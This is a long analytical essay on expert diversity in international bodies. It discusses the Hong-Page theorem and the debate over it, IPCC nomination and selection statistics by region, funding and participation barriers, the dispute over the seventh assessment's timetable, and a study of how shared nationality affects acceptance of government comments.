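Hong and Page also proved that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a random group of solvers outperforms an equally large group of the top performers from a larger random draw. Both draws are from the same pool, with repeats allowed. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that none always finds the best answer, that for every answer short of the best some solver will move to a different one, and that one solver is the best on average.

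*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a small example. It has four possible answers, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three solvers, here called P, Q and R. The table shows the value each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Starting value | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
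| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

P is the best individual, with an average of 0.75. A second copy of P doesn't raise that average, because it gets stuck wherever the first does. Pairing P with R doesn't raise it either, because R can't do anything that P can't. The best pair is P and Q, who always reach 1 because Q can continue from 0.5, where P stops, and P can continue from 0.75. Q and R average 0.81, so two weaker solvers beat the best one here. Romaniega writes that no group without P can outperform P, but this pair does on the paper's own measure.

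### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem was false as stated, because two answers might be equally good and solvers could move between them without making progress. Assuming that every answer has a different value fixes this, but Thompson argued that the theorem is then trivial, because its assumptions already imply that the whole pool together always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails.

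Thompson's other main complaint was about the groups the theorem compares. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group of fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will come up far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" picked from them will all be copies of that solver. The random group wins because it contains all six solvers, including the best.

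That is very different from the question Hong and Page used to introduce their paper, which was whether an organisation choosing 20 people from 1,000 applicants should hire the top scorers or pick at random. As Romaniega points out, the theorem doesn't compare those two groups. Hong and Page did say that identical top performers were an artefact of the simplified version they published, and that in a more general version the top performers are only similar. But 20 leading toxicologists from different laboratories may not be similar enough for the argument to work, and finding out would take empirical evidence.

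Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to have the highest possible diversity score. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, and Thompson concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the original result.

Defenders have replied, I think rightly, that what matters is how many different steps a group has between them, and that Hong and Page's diversity score measures this badly. The score compares two lists position by position, so (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. Both are among the ten best solvers that Thompson lists, which together use only ten of the 20 possible step lengths. The ten random solvers listed with them use 19. The random group had better coverage, much as the panel with the rice expert did.

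The choice of problem is harder to defend. On Hong and Page's circle, knowing the value of one point doesn't help a solver predict the next, so there is little for an expert to know. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* reports that groups of top performers do better on smoother and more realistic problems, although a larger pool of methods can give diverse groups the advantage again. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. Romaniega derived an "ability trumps diversity" theorem by changing the assumptions, which mainly shows how much the result depends on them.

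Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

Even a sound version of Hong and Page's argument would not by itself justify regional seats, because it concerns differences in how people approach problems. They thought geography might influence those differences, but warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* cautions against applying conclusions about one kind of diversity to another without justifying the step. Two chemists from different continents who trained in the same laboratory may well approach a problem in the same way.

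The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer, but the Stockholm committee's members did not agree on that when they argued over read-across in Rome.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research on real groups, which found that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group is estimating a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. A chemicals committee does both kinds of work. Using patchy data from dozens of countries to estimate how much of a pesticide farm workers absorb resembles the first kind, and members from different regions could plausibly improve the estimate. Deciding whether one dioxin's toxicity can be inferred from another's is closer to the second, so a weak appointment is likely to do more harm there.

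## How experts are nominated and chosen

How much expertise a treaty body loses through a regional quota depends largely on how many qualified candidates the region puts forward. On most treaty bodies, governments nominate the candidates. A government that nominates one person for one seat has in effect made the appointment, while selectors have more influence when nominees outnumber places. The IPCC receives almost six nominations for every author it appoints and publishes figures for both stages, so readers can use its records to check whether a regional imbalance starts at nomination or at selection.

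### From national focal point to chapter team

The IPCC has three working groups, and each writes one main part of an assessment. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. Coordinating lead authors run each chapter team, lead authors write the text, and review editors check that the team deals with outside comments. Published counts of IPCC authors usually include all three roles.

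In March 2025 the IPCC invited governments, observer organisations and its own bureau members to nominate people for its seventh report. It asked candidates to fill in a form, prepare a CV of at most four pages in English and contact their national focal point, usually an official in an environment ministry or weather service. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, warned candidates that the IPCC's secretariat lacked the capacity to take applications directly and that some focal points would stop accepting them before the IPCC's deadline of 17 April. Italy's deadline was 10 April and Kenya's was 14 April.

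Focal points handle applications differently from country to country. Adam Standring, a sociologist who studies the IPCC, said in an interview with the climate news site Carbon Brief that some governments advertise the call and collect the CVs, some make their own selection first, and in some the process is political and applicants have to be "friendly" to the government (Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*).

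In Britain, the IPCC focal point, who works in the energy ministry, reviews each application and nominates those who meet its criteria, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025). But Hughes reports in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* that a small panel reviewed 154 British applications for the fifth report and put all of them forward. The IPCC appointed 63 British authors, equal to 41% of the number put forward, although some may have come by another route.

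Observer organisations, which include UN bodies, universities and campaign groups, can also nominate experts. One African author of the sixth report told Tandon that they never heard back from their national focal point and had to apply through an international organisation instead.

Each working group's bureau, made up of co-chairs and vice-chairs elected by governments, then chooses the authors. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), it can also appoint people whom nobody nominated if it knows them through their publications. The bureau should aim for a range of views and expertise, geographical representation, a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, and gender balance. Each team should have "at least one and normally two or more from developing countries". This minimum is soft because it is an aim, like the other criteria, but the bureau has to tell governments afterwards how far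 it achieved these aims.

Competition for places has increased. The IPCC appointed 831 of 3,598 nominees for the fifth report (23%) and 721 of 2,858 for the sixth (25%). For the seventh, it appointed 664 of 3,771 (18%), according to its letter to governments (IPCC, 2025). The last rate slightly understates a person's chances because 3,771 is the sum of the candidates for each of the three working groups, which counts many experts more than once.

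### Working Group III's selection in 2025

IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) describes how that group chose its authors and review editors. It had 1,211 nominees, of whom 590 (49%) came from developing countries and economies in transition (mainly formerly communist states). Within four days of the deadline, support staff had compiled the names and sorted them by field of expertise. Bureau members then spent almost six weeks ranking the nominees independently. For each of the 15 chapters, they looked for one coordinating lead author, four lead authors and one review editor. They discussed the coordinating lead authors online in early June and the lead authors on 25 June, then met in Geneva from 30 June to 2 July to settle the teams.

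The bureau chose 222 people, 113 of them from developing countries and economies in transition. The published table gives this share as 52%, but 113 of 222 is 51%. If the bureau had chosen at random from the nominees, the expected number from these countries would have been about 108. The actual number was about five higher, a difference small enough to arise by chance.

The rule about developing countries probably had little effect on this result. It requires two people for each of 15 chapters, or 30 in total, and the bureau chose 113 from these countries, or between seven and eight per chapter. The rule does not cover the roughly 30 review editors, but even if all of them came from developing countries, the remaining authors would still average more than five per chapter. Some chapters could have only one or two despite this average, so the minimum may still have mattered for a few teams.

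The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) and *Report by Working Group II* (2025) allow the same comparison for the other two groups. "Developing" in the table includes economies in transition.

| Working group | Nominees | Of these, developing | Authors | Of these, developing | Selection rate, developing | Selection rate, developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,019 | 485 (48%) | 193 | 88 (46%) | 18.1% | 19.7% |
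| II | 1,541 | 782 (51%) | 249 | 139 (56%) | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| III | 1,211 | 590 (49%) | 222 | 113 (51%) | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| All | 3,771 | 1,857 (49%) | 664 | 340 (51%) | 18.3% | 16.9% |

Overall, nominees from developing countries were chosen at a slightly higher rate than other nominees in 2025. But earlier, for the sixth report, they made up 48% of Working Group II's nominees and only 44% of its authors.

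### Whether the imbalance starts at nomination or selection

A roughly even split still underrepresents developing countries by population, since they have well over three-quarters of the world's people. The category is also very broad, covering both China and Malawi. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, including India, supplied only 14% of authors in the sixth assessment cycle.

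A breakdown by region is more informative. Working Groups I and II published one for the seventh report, using six regions that differ from the UN's five groups. Their combined figures follow.

| Region | Nominees | Share of nominees | Authors | Share of authors | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 286 | 11% | 66 | 15% | 23% |
| Asia | 670 | 26% | 73 | 17% | 11% |
| Europe | 824 | 32% | 122 | 28% | 15% |
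| North and Central America, Caribbean | 370 | 14% | 78 | 18% | 21% |
| South America | 214 | 8% | 50 | 11% | 23% |
| South-West Pacific | 196 | 8% | 53 | 12% | 27% |

African nominees were about twice as likely as Asian nominees to become authors. Africa's shortage of authors therefore begins with too few nominations, which the selectors partly offset. Asia had plenty of nominees, but its share fell at selection. This may be because most Asian nominees came from a few large countries and competed with one another for a handful of places, as the bureaux wanted balance within regions as well as between them. The regional totals aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

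More nominations do not always bring more authors either. In Working Group I, African nominees rose from 54 for the sixth report to 95 for the seventh, but African authors fell from 25 to 22. The group had fewer places to fill, so Africa's share stayed at 11%, as one would expect if the bureau had a rough share for each region in mind. In Working Group II, by contrast, African nominees rose from 101 to 191 and African authors from 25 to 44.

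Similar selection rates do not prove that the selectors judged everyone fairly, because the nominees may differ. Hughes reports that all three bureaux used publication records and journal rankings to compare candidates for the fifth and sixth reports. Such measures favour people with large research budgets who write in English. In a major journal index in 2003, 66% of the science journals and 85% of the social science journals came from English-speaking countries. Selectors have sometimes adjusted the measures for candidates from poorer regions. If the adjustments were about as large as the bias, the selection rates would look equal.

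In Working Groups I and II, 37% of nominees who had already been IPCC authors or review editors were chosen for the seventh report, compared with 13% of newcomers. Some of this advantage is presumably deserved, since a chapter team needs people who know how an assessment works. But most earlier authors worked in rich countries, so favoring experience preserves part of the old imbalance even if nobody considers nationality. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst and lead author of the sixth report, told Tandon that bureau members were also likely to choose people they knew, including their own co-authors.

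The bureaux can choose authors whose overall makeup differs from that of the nominees. Across the three groups, women were 38% of nominees and 46% of authors, a gain of seven percentage points, while the share from developing countries rose by two points. The selectors could apparently have raised that share further, but may not have felt much need to because developing countries already accounted for nearly half of nominations. Money also limited them. The IPCC records that Working Group II weighed geography against the funds available for authors from developing countries.

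A higher body can also send a list back. The IPCC's full bureau did this with Working Group I's author list for the fifth report and asked for better geographical balance. According to Hughes, such demands have frustrated people who compile and amend these lists, and they have responded that some focal points in developing countries nominated nobody.

When the IPCC surveyed its 194 member governments about the fourth report, only 38 replied, 22 of them from developing countries or economies in transition. Half of those 22 had made no nominations, while more than 90% of the respondents from developed countries had made some. Governments that did not reply were probably less engaged than those that did, so the true share that made no nominations may have been higher.

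Selection rates leave out people whom nobody nominated, and their number is hard to estimate. Csanadi (2023), in *The IPCC's Lack of Geographically Diverse Expertise May Be Stymieing Climate Efforts*, rejects the idea that Africa simply has too few experts and cites a database of more than 170 African organisations that work on climate. That count includes policy and legal groups and gives little indication of how many individuals could lead a chapter on a subject such as ocean circulation. A ranking of the world's top 1,000 climate scientists, which Hughes cites, included only five from Africa, but such rankings undercount African experts because they reward publications and citations, which African researchers have trouble accumulating. The number of qualified candidates must lie somewhere between what these two sources suggest, and it probably differs by subject. A shortage is more plausible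 in climate modelling, which needs expensive computers, than in farming or urban planning.

### Counting authors by institution and by citizenship

Tandon found that institutions in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, supplied 11% of authors for the first IPCC report in 1990 and 38% for the sixth. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) puts the figure for the seventh at 42%, or 280 people. Much of the change came from a fall in the United States' share, from almost 30% of authors in 1990 to about 10% by the sixth report.

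The IPCC lists each author's citizenship and the country where the author works. Of the seventh report's 664 authors, half are citizens of countries in the Global South, while 42% work at institutions there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, for example, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile.

Moving from one Southern country to another doesn't affect the gap between the institutional and citizenship figures. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work abroad, but those in Nepal or Malaysia count as Southern either way. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, and only five of them are Saudi citizens. Any Europeans among the other eight would narrow the gap, because they would raise the institutional figure but not the citizenship one.

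The IPCC's headline figures seem to be based on citizenship. The IPCC (2025) announced that 51% of the authors came from developing countries and economies in transition and that they represented 111 countries, whereas Carbon Brief counted 90 countries by workplace. The IPCC's 51% and Carbon Brief's 50% also measure slightly different things, because the IPCC's category includes some Eastern European countries that Carbon Brief assigns to the North. The trend since 1990 is based on institutions because the early reports lack citizenship data.

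Counts by citizenship do not show where authors work, as Saheb's own case illustrates. Saheb has French and Algerian nationality, lives in Paris and first applied through the French focal point, which warned that the competition would be extremely tough. On its advice, Saheb arranged for Algeria to submit the application with French support, and the IPCC accepted it. The citizenship figures therefore include an Algerian author, although nobody working in Algeria joined the team. The appointment does little to build up research institutions in Africa or to include the views of people who currently work there, though Saheb may well know Algerian conditions better than most colleagues in Paris.

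Counting by institution has the opposite weakness. A Kenyan who moved to London last year counts as British, even though their first-hand knowledge and contacts would be useful to a chapter on East Africa. A Dutch researcher on a two-year contract in Cape Town counts as African. Neither measure records where people trained or did their fieldwork. Publishing both counts at least makes it harder for a body to choose the more flattering one.

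### The case for letting governments nominate

Part of the case for having national officials nominate experts is practical. The IPCC's secretariat cannot vet thousands of applicants from 195 countries, and an official who deals with the national weather service and universities should know who is competent. The IPCC encourages national focal points to keep databases of past authors and reviewers. Hughes writes that Australia and New Zealand, which have well-established nomination procedures, had five times the global average number of authors in the first four reports. Both countries also have strong climate science and long experience on the bureau, so good procedures can explain only part of the difference.

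Officials may also know only some of their country's experts. In the IPCC's early years, many British nominees were researchers the government already knew because it funded their work, and they came from a few institutions. A focal point who contacts only people they already know may miss good scientists at provincial universities.

Governments may also take more responsibility for a report if they helped choose who wrote it. According to the draft record of the IPCC's February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou (IPCC, 2025), a speaker at the opening credited the China Meteorological Administration with nominating "numerous outstanding Chinese scientists". Such pride is useful to the IPCC, which needs governments to approve its summaries line by line, but it does not guarantee their cooperation. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* records that the IPCC's chair suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa in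 October 2026 because governments could not agree on the timetable for the seventh report or the 2027 budget.

The strongest argument for formal nominations is what happens without them. Standring told Tandon that in the early days an invitation often came in a phone call from a friend or colleague. Working Group I's first report had 35 authors from 12 countries. Brazil, China and India were the only developing countries represented, with one lead author each. The share of authors from the global South rose as the process became more formal, although the growth of science there must account for much of the rise.

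Chapter teams still recruit contributing authors informally, without nomination. These contributors supply a graph, some data or a short passage. Hughes notes that they tend to be colleagues of the appointed authors or in the same academic networks. In the first four assessments, 90% of them came from countries that the UN climate treaty lists as industrialised or in transition. Some imbalance is to be expected, because teams often need something specific from a large modelling centre. Still, the figure suggests that taking governments out of the process would not by itself make it more open to people from poorer countries.

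### The case against

In 2010, after errors were found in the IPCC's fourth report, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The resulting report, *Climate change assessments*, drew on contributions from more than 400 people. Many scientists from developing countries complained that focal points did not always nominate the best volunteers, either because the focal points did not know them or because they gave politics more weight than qualifications. The reviewers concluded that the pool of nominees might not reflect the expertise available in these countries.

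The review also found that few contributors knew why the bureaux chose some nominees over others, and that many thought the criteria arbitrary. The reviewers recommended formal criteria and procedures. In comments that the IPCC (2010) circulated to governments, IPCC leaders replied that they had already made substantial improvements. Working Groups I and III had used formal indicators of expertise for the fifth report, while Working Group II had judged each CV as a whole. The leaders doubted that such different fields could use the same procedure. They also saw scope for more nominations from developing countries and suggested that bureau members and observer organisations help find candidates. By 2025 the bureaux were helping to run almost 20 regional webinars to encourage applications.

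The complaints about focal points are testimony, much of it from people whose governments had passed them over, and they cannot show how many qualified critics governments keep out. But governments have a clear incentive to exclude critics. A ministry that expects an awkward finding can nominate its own staff or ignore an email from an outspoken academic. Researchers who have studied nominations to IPBES, the biodiversity assessment body, describe similar problems, including competition between national institutions over whose expertise counts and questions about whether a candidate will support government policy.

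People may also distrust experts who have done nothing wrong. The seventh report's author list includes five people from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Saudi Arabia and, according to Tandon, an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco. Energy specialists clearly belong in a report about cutting emissions, but the list doesn't show who nominated them. If Saudi officials did, readers will wonder whether they chose these people for their knowledge or to serve their employers' interests. Experts who apply through an open call, as candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI could, don't depend on their government's approval in the same way.

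A biased nominator can do more harm when experts have fewer other routes to nomination. The UN Convention to Combat Desertification gives governments unusually complete control. Under Article 24, its parties keep a roster of independent experts whom they have nominated in writing, and they must choose the members of any temporary scientific panel from that roster. Nominees should have expertise and experience in the relevant fields, but a government can still prefer loyal officials who have both, and a critic it leaves out can't join a panel unless another government nominates them. For the IPCC, the same critic could seek nomination from an observer organisation.

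### When a government withdraws

In 2025 the US State Department cancelled its usual process for nominating experts to the IPCC, only weeks before the deadline. Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC* explains that the process normally began with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In February the government had sent no State Department representatives to the Hangzhou meeting. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that NASA had also blocked one of its own participants from attending and cut funding for a unit that supported IPCC authors.

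Ten American universities and research institutions that already had observer status formed an alliance in March, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU). They invited researchers to put themselves forward through a web portal and submitted more than 280 nominations in April. Tandon counted 55 authors at American institutions on the seventh report, second only to Britain. Without the alliance, most of these people would have needed to find another organisation or government to nominate them at short notice.

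The number of American authors was still lower than before. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* reported that the total was as high as in the previous cycle, but Carbon Brief had counted 74 on the sixth report. (The same article gives 46 for the seventh, probably because it counts citizens.) The government's absence may explain only part of the fall from 74 to 55, since the IPCC appointed fewer authors overall and the American share had been shrinking since 1990. Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance, was not troubled by the smaller number, because it had made space for others.

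In January 2026 the administration announced that it intended to withdraw from the IPCC. More than 70 US citizens and US-based experts were serving on its reports and committees at the time, and the alliance said they would continue. By then it had nominated another 33 people for a report on carbon removal and raised money for travel, which the government used to support. This arrangement keeps American knowledge in the reports but can't give the US government a sense of ownership over them.

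Few countries could copy the alliance, because it depended on wealthy universities that already had observer status and a large scientific society able to run a national call within weeks. If a small African government stopped answering the IPCC's letters, its scientists would have to rely on international organisations or a focal point in another country to nominate them.

The rules of other bodies would also have made the rescue harder. IPBES accepts nominations from universities and other stakeholders but caps their nominees at 20% of the places on an assessment. American academics would have had to compete for those places with stakeholder nominees from the rest of the world. When the Eastern European group nominated nobody for the Stockholm Convention's review committee in 2025, no university or academy could offer a candidate instead.

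## What appointed experts can contribute

An expert appointed to an IPCC chapter team or a treaty committee has to get to its meetings, keep up with the research and argue with colleagues, often in a second or third language. Experts from poorer countries tend to have less support for this work. A team can therefore have a regionally balanced membership while a few well-funded members do most of the writing.

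### Travel, time and access to research

A trust fund that depends heavily on voluntary contributions pays for authors from developing countries and economies in transition to travel to IPCC meetings. The IPCC's *WGIII Implementation Plan* (2025) budgets for 15 chapter teams of about 16 people, half of them from these countries, so the fund would have to support about 120 people for one working group alone. But in the first half of 2025 the fund received only 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 2.9 million, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). The United States, which had provided 30% of direct contributions over the IPCC's lifetime, gave nothing in those six months.

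Governments must also agree on a budget before the secretariat can spend the money it has, and in late 2026 they nearly failed to do so. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December budget talks quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and IPCC contributor, who wrote that without an agreement the secretariat could not have paid for in-person author meetings. Authors with their own travel grants might have met anyway, so a freeze would have most harmed those who rely on the fund.

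Meeting online spares participants the fare and the visa application, but it creates other obstacles. Before the IPCC's online session in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable facilities. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. These were government delegations, but authors in the same countries presumably have similar trouble with power and connections.

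IPCC authors are unpaid. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, surveyed 225 people who had worked on the fifth or sixth report, 19% of those they invited. Asked why they became authors, 60% mentioned greater visibility in their field and 58% better access to academic networks. About a quarter wanted a track record for later academic or political appointments. Academics benefit most from such rewards, and about 80% of the people who wrote the sixth report's mitigation volume worked at universities or research institutes. An irrigation engineer or a pesticide inspector gains less, and their employer loses them for weeks. The survey can't show how many such people turned the work down, because it covered only people who had accepted.

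Linda Yanti Sulistiawati, an Indonesian law professor and a lead author of the IPCC's sixth report, found the workload manageable because a professor has to read the new research anyway. In the IPCC Working Group II newsletter interview *Candid sharing by past and present IPCC author, Dr. Linda Yanti Sulistiawati*, she said she tried to include the perspectives of developing countries in her sections, but there was less literature from those countries to assess. This is one person's experience, although the Working Group was using the newsletter to recruit authors and had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

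IPCC authors mainly assess existing research, so unpublished local knowledge is hard for them to use. Sulistiawati said that teams can ask contributing authors to help fill gaps. However, few contributing authors to the early assessments came from developing countries, so this help often came from the places that already had the most literature. A treaty committee may be freer to draw on its members' practical experience, but they also need data when others challenge their claims.

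Language and rank also affect an expert's influence. The IPCC works in English, so a fluent speaker can redraft a disputed sentence while a less fluent colleague is still working out the objection. A lead author may be responsible for only a few pages, so counts that combine lead authors with coordinating lead authors can hide an imbalance in who makes the decisions.

### What the IPCC has tried

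At the Lima session in October 2025, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, listed several efforts to help. According to the draft record (IPCC (2026)), these included wider access to scientific literature for authors from developing countries, more support for chapter scientists and an expert meeting on diversity and inclusion. Chapter scientists are usually early-career researchers who help a team with tasks such as managing references and checking drafts.

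Journal access removes an obstacle, but it doesn't help where no studies have been done. Chapter scientists can save an overworked author many hours, but there are far more applicants than places. The IPCC chose six for its special report on cities from more than 1,320 applications.

It is hard to say how much these remedies help. It is easy to count the people who received a ticket or a library login, but that count doesn't show whether they wrote more of the text or won more arguments. A better test would compare similar authors with and without the support to see which of them stayed to the end and whose sections survived review. Until someone does that, the main argument for these remedies is that they address obstacles authors describe.

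### The dispute over the seventh report's timetable

Another possible remedy is extra time, which governments have argued about since January 2024. Many want all three main parts of the IPCC's seventh report in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress on climate change. Others want at least one part to come later so that developing countries have more time to contribute and review drafts.

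Governments narrowed the choice to four timetables at the Addis Ababa session in October 2026, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets them out.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

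Option 1 came from the co-chairs of the working groups, and option 3 follows submissions from Saudi Arabia and India. Their timing is the same for the physical science report but differs by nine months for the impacts report and ten for the mitigation report.

India's main argument was that experts would begin reviewing the first drafts in August 2026, although some chapters needed research that did not yet exist. According to Third World Network, a group of NGO observers, India's delegates asked, "Who will produce literature?" and added that authors from developing countries need a long time to publish. If the deadlines for citing new papers come early, the chapters will rely more on research from countries that fund and publish it quickly.

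The other argument is that a ministry with two climate specialists can't easily review a thousand-page draft on impacts while another on mitigation is waiting. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser" and said a compressed one would disadvantage authors and coordinating agencies in developing countries. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and to approval sessions crowded into a few months.

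Time pressure can also exclude governments from decisions. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reported that the Hangzhou session in early 2025 ended 30 hours late and that some delegations missed the final decisions. The Lima session excluded nobody in this way, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) called a significant win for inclusivity.

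Yet many of the countries with the least capacity want the reports sooner. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that the Alliance of Small Island States and the least developed countries pushed for 2028, along with many developed countries. Vanuatu argued that a delay would leave countries without important science before key international meetings. *Pacific Civil Society Calls for Timely IPCC AR7 Reports* (Kava, 2026) records a similar appeal, made before the Addis Ababa session by the Pacific Islands Climate Action Network, which has more than 290 member organisations. According to Climate Analytics (2025), supporters of this timetable believe that dedicated efforts, rather than delay, improve inclusivity.

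In Lima the co-chairs tried to meet the objections by lengthening the review periods and spacing out the approval sessions. Opponents still rejected the plan because some reviews would overlap. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the talks for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the blocking governments had genuine concerns about equity in climate modelling and about whether the co-chairs engaged with their proposals. But she thought the timing concerns could be overcome and suspected the governments were using them to hide other motives. She noted that small islands and many of the least developed countries, which have even less capacity, had not raised the same complaints about review times.

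Some of the countries seeking delay depend on fossil fuels and might prefer a weaker stocktake. That motive explains Kenya's position less easily, and Kenya has rejected the suggestion that its position is political, as the title of Matiashe (2026), *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics*, indicates. Short reviews may also hurt small islands, which may accept this because they need the findings soon. Their support for 2028 is good evidence of their priorities but weaker evidence that speed doesn't harm participation.

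Nine or ten extra months would probably help reviewers more than researchers. Officials could read one draft at a time, and some papers already under review at journals would become citable. But few research groups could plan, fund, carry out and publish a new field study in that time. A longer schedule also means more work for unpaid authors. The chair's background paper had identified a risk of losing authors, which Russia dismissed as minimal in the Addis Ababa talks. If some did leave, the first might well be those without institutional support, whom the extra time is meant to help.

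Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) records that the Addis Ababa session was the sixth at which governments failed to agree. They resumed online on 1 December and settled a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December, but postponed the timetable decision until their next in-person session. Skea had warned in April 2026 that publishing all three parts by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted more time have largely got it because of the deadlock. Their opponents have also lost part of what they wanted, because under all four options the impacts and mitigation reports would appear after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

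### What assessments have left out

If experts from poorer countries could take part fully, the text might not change much, but one reason to expect a difference is that past assessments have sometimes served these countries badly. Biermann's *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* examined that complaint when global assessments were fairly new. Biermann found many components that favoured neither North nor South, but also several instances in which assessments overlooked the South's interests or worked against them.

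Biermann found that assessments had excluded certain information, framed the problem in a way that supported a particular view, or used one method where another was available. The choice of method can matter even when every number is correct. For example, ranking countries by total emissions makes India look like a far larger part of the problem than ranking them by emissions per person. An Indian author would probably notice which ranking a draft used, but a careful colleague from elsewhere might too.

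Biermann concluded that, as a first step, assessments urgently needed more participation by experts from developing countries. Although the instances of bias show a problem, they don't show that different authors would have corrected it, especially where the missing information had never been collected.

Testing that would require comparing who wrote each report with what it contains. Zeigermann, in *Assessing the Nexus Between Authorship Diversity and Knowledge Representation*, designed such a study of the Global Environment Outlook, the UN Environment Programme's main assessment. It combines an analysis of the text and references of two decades of reports with data on their authors. Zeigermann does not assume that diverse authorship leads to a balanced treatment of knowledge. Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because research from developing countries grew over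 the same period and later teams could have cited more of it whatever their nationality.

### Shared nationality in the 2022 mitigation summary

Crippa and Bayer had more detailed data on the narrower question of whether governments get more changes into a text when its authors work in their country. They studied the Summary for Policymakers of the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation. Governments send written comments on a draft of this summary before they approve it, and the authors decide what to change.

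Governments submitted 4,954 comments. Crippa and Bayer excluded purely editorial comments, those from the European Union, and those that made several points or referred to several passages, which left 3,646. Research assistants compared the drafts before and after the comments and recorded whether the drafts' authors had made a change in response and whether they had deleted anything. Two coders agreed on 86% of the judgements about changes and 94% of those about deletions.

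Each passage of the summary cites the chapters behind it, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the responsible authors. One American comment, for example, was a question about why solar power had a smaller share of the electricity market than wind when their capacity was similar. The passage drew on two chapters with a total of 24 authors. Four worked in the United States, three of them at universities, so American academics made up 12.5% of the authors. The authors added an explanation to the caption, and the comment counted as accepted.

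"Nationality" in this study means the country where an author works, because that country's government has the most influence over the author's career. About 77% of the authors were also citizens of the country where they worked.

On average, authors accepted 31% of comments. The United States and Germany, which had many authors, each had a success rate of 37%, and Australia had 43%. But richer countries may have more authors and also write better comments, so these figures alone prove little. Crippa and Bayer therefore used the model

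acceptance = β × share of authors from the commenting country + country effect + passage effect + error

The country effect covers anything that makes a government's comments generally more successful, such as good English or a large staff. The passage effect covers anything that makes one part of the summary easier to change than another. β then depends on whether a government does better than its usual record on passages where it has more authors than usual. The table shows the estimated change for each increase of ten percentage points in that share, with standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty, in brackets.

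| Authors counted | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| University academics | +7 points (1) | +2 points (1) |
| Academics and research institute staff | +5 points (2) | +1 point (1) |
| Everyone else, including officials and company staff | +5 points (3) | 0 points (2) |

The predicted chance that a country's comment is accepted rises from 43% when none of the authors are academics working in that country to 63% when about a third are. In a team of 24, one more such academic would raise the chance by about three percentage points. That is a small increase for a single comment, but the United States sent 540 comments.

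The acceptance result held when Crippa and Bayer removed any one country or passage, counted only the authors named on the summary, or allowed for the length and readability of comments. Shared nationality made no difference to editorial comments, where governments have little at stake. The evidence on deletions is weaker. The predicted chance doubled, from 4% to 8%, but the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and was indistinguishable from zero in an alternative model for yes-or-no outcomes.

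The coding also gives every change equal weight. When the authors agreed to India's request to delete the word "potential", that counted as much as rewriting a paragraph would have. The study can therefore show how often governments succeeded, but not how far they moved the report towards their interests.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Crippa and Bayer looked across 42 governments and 152 IPCC passages for signs that governments had arranged for friendly authors to handle the passages they cared about. Governments were no more likely to comment on a passage when its authors worked in their country. The IPCC's bureau chooses the authors, which makes such arrangements difficult.

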